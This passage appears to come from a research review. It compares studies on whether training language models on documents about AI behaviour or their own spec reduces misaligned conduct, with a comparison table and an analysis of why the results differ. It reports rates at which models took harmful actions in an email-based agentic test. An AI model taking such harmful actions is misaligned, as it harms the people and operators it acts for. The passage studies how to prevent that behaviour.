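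The email experiment held up better. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results, although midtraining's advantage over fine-tuning with written reasoning was only about 3 points on Qwen3. They then replaced some fine-tuning answers with ones that violated the spec. With 2% of such answers, the midtrained Qwen2.5 model's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without midtraining. With 20%, the rate reached 67%, the same as the original model's. Unlike in most of the charter tests, midtraining still helped here when some examples conflicted with it.

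### Why the studies disagree

| | Model | Documents | Later training | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 billion tokens about AIs in general | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | Large on written questions |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | 340 million tokens from the same collection | SFT and RL on reasoning, no safety data | Small on the same questions, inconsistent elsewhere |
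| Li and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | 41 million tokens about the model's own spec | SFT on examples that follow the spec | Large in the email test |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Descriptions of Gemini's own traits | SFT on examples of those traits | Positive on most tests |
| Baines and colleagues | 12 to 110 billion parameters | Up to 1 billion tokens of midtraining on an invented job | SFT or RL on the job | Large with ambiguous SFT, small with conflicting examples or RL |

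Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Models with 6.9 billion and 110 billion parameters were among those that showed the largest effects, and in Baines and colleagues' tests, midtraining had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model but worked on the larger ones. The number of tokens doesn't explain it either, since Li and colleagues used far fewer than OpenAI. The documents' share of all training could still matter, as it did for Lu and colleagues. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its model's pretraining set, but its 340 million tokens were probably well below the 1% share that Tice and colleagues used.

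Differences in testing explain much of the conflict between Tice and colleagues' results and OpenAI's. Both found an effect on questions that resembled the documents, but OpenAI found that it faded on less similar tests. Tice and colleagues used only written questions with two possible answers, so they might have seen the same decline if they had tested conversations or tool use.

The email results need another explanation, because that test was also far from the training data. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the behavior described in them, while OpenAI deliberately included none. Midtraining alone did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests, so the missing examples may largely explain OpenAI's negative result. The content of the documents could matter too, because stories about other AIs may influence a model less than an explanation of how it should behave and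 why.

RL is the other likely cause, but the evidence is mixed. RL weakened the effect of midtraining in Baines and colleagues' experiment, but Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), which they cite, found that the benefits of training on documents about a constitution persisted through RL. None of the five studies in the table combined documents about a model's own spec, matching examples and then long RL on reasoning tasks, so we can't use them to separate the effect of RL from that of the missing examples.
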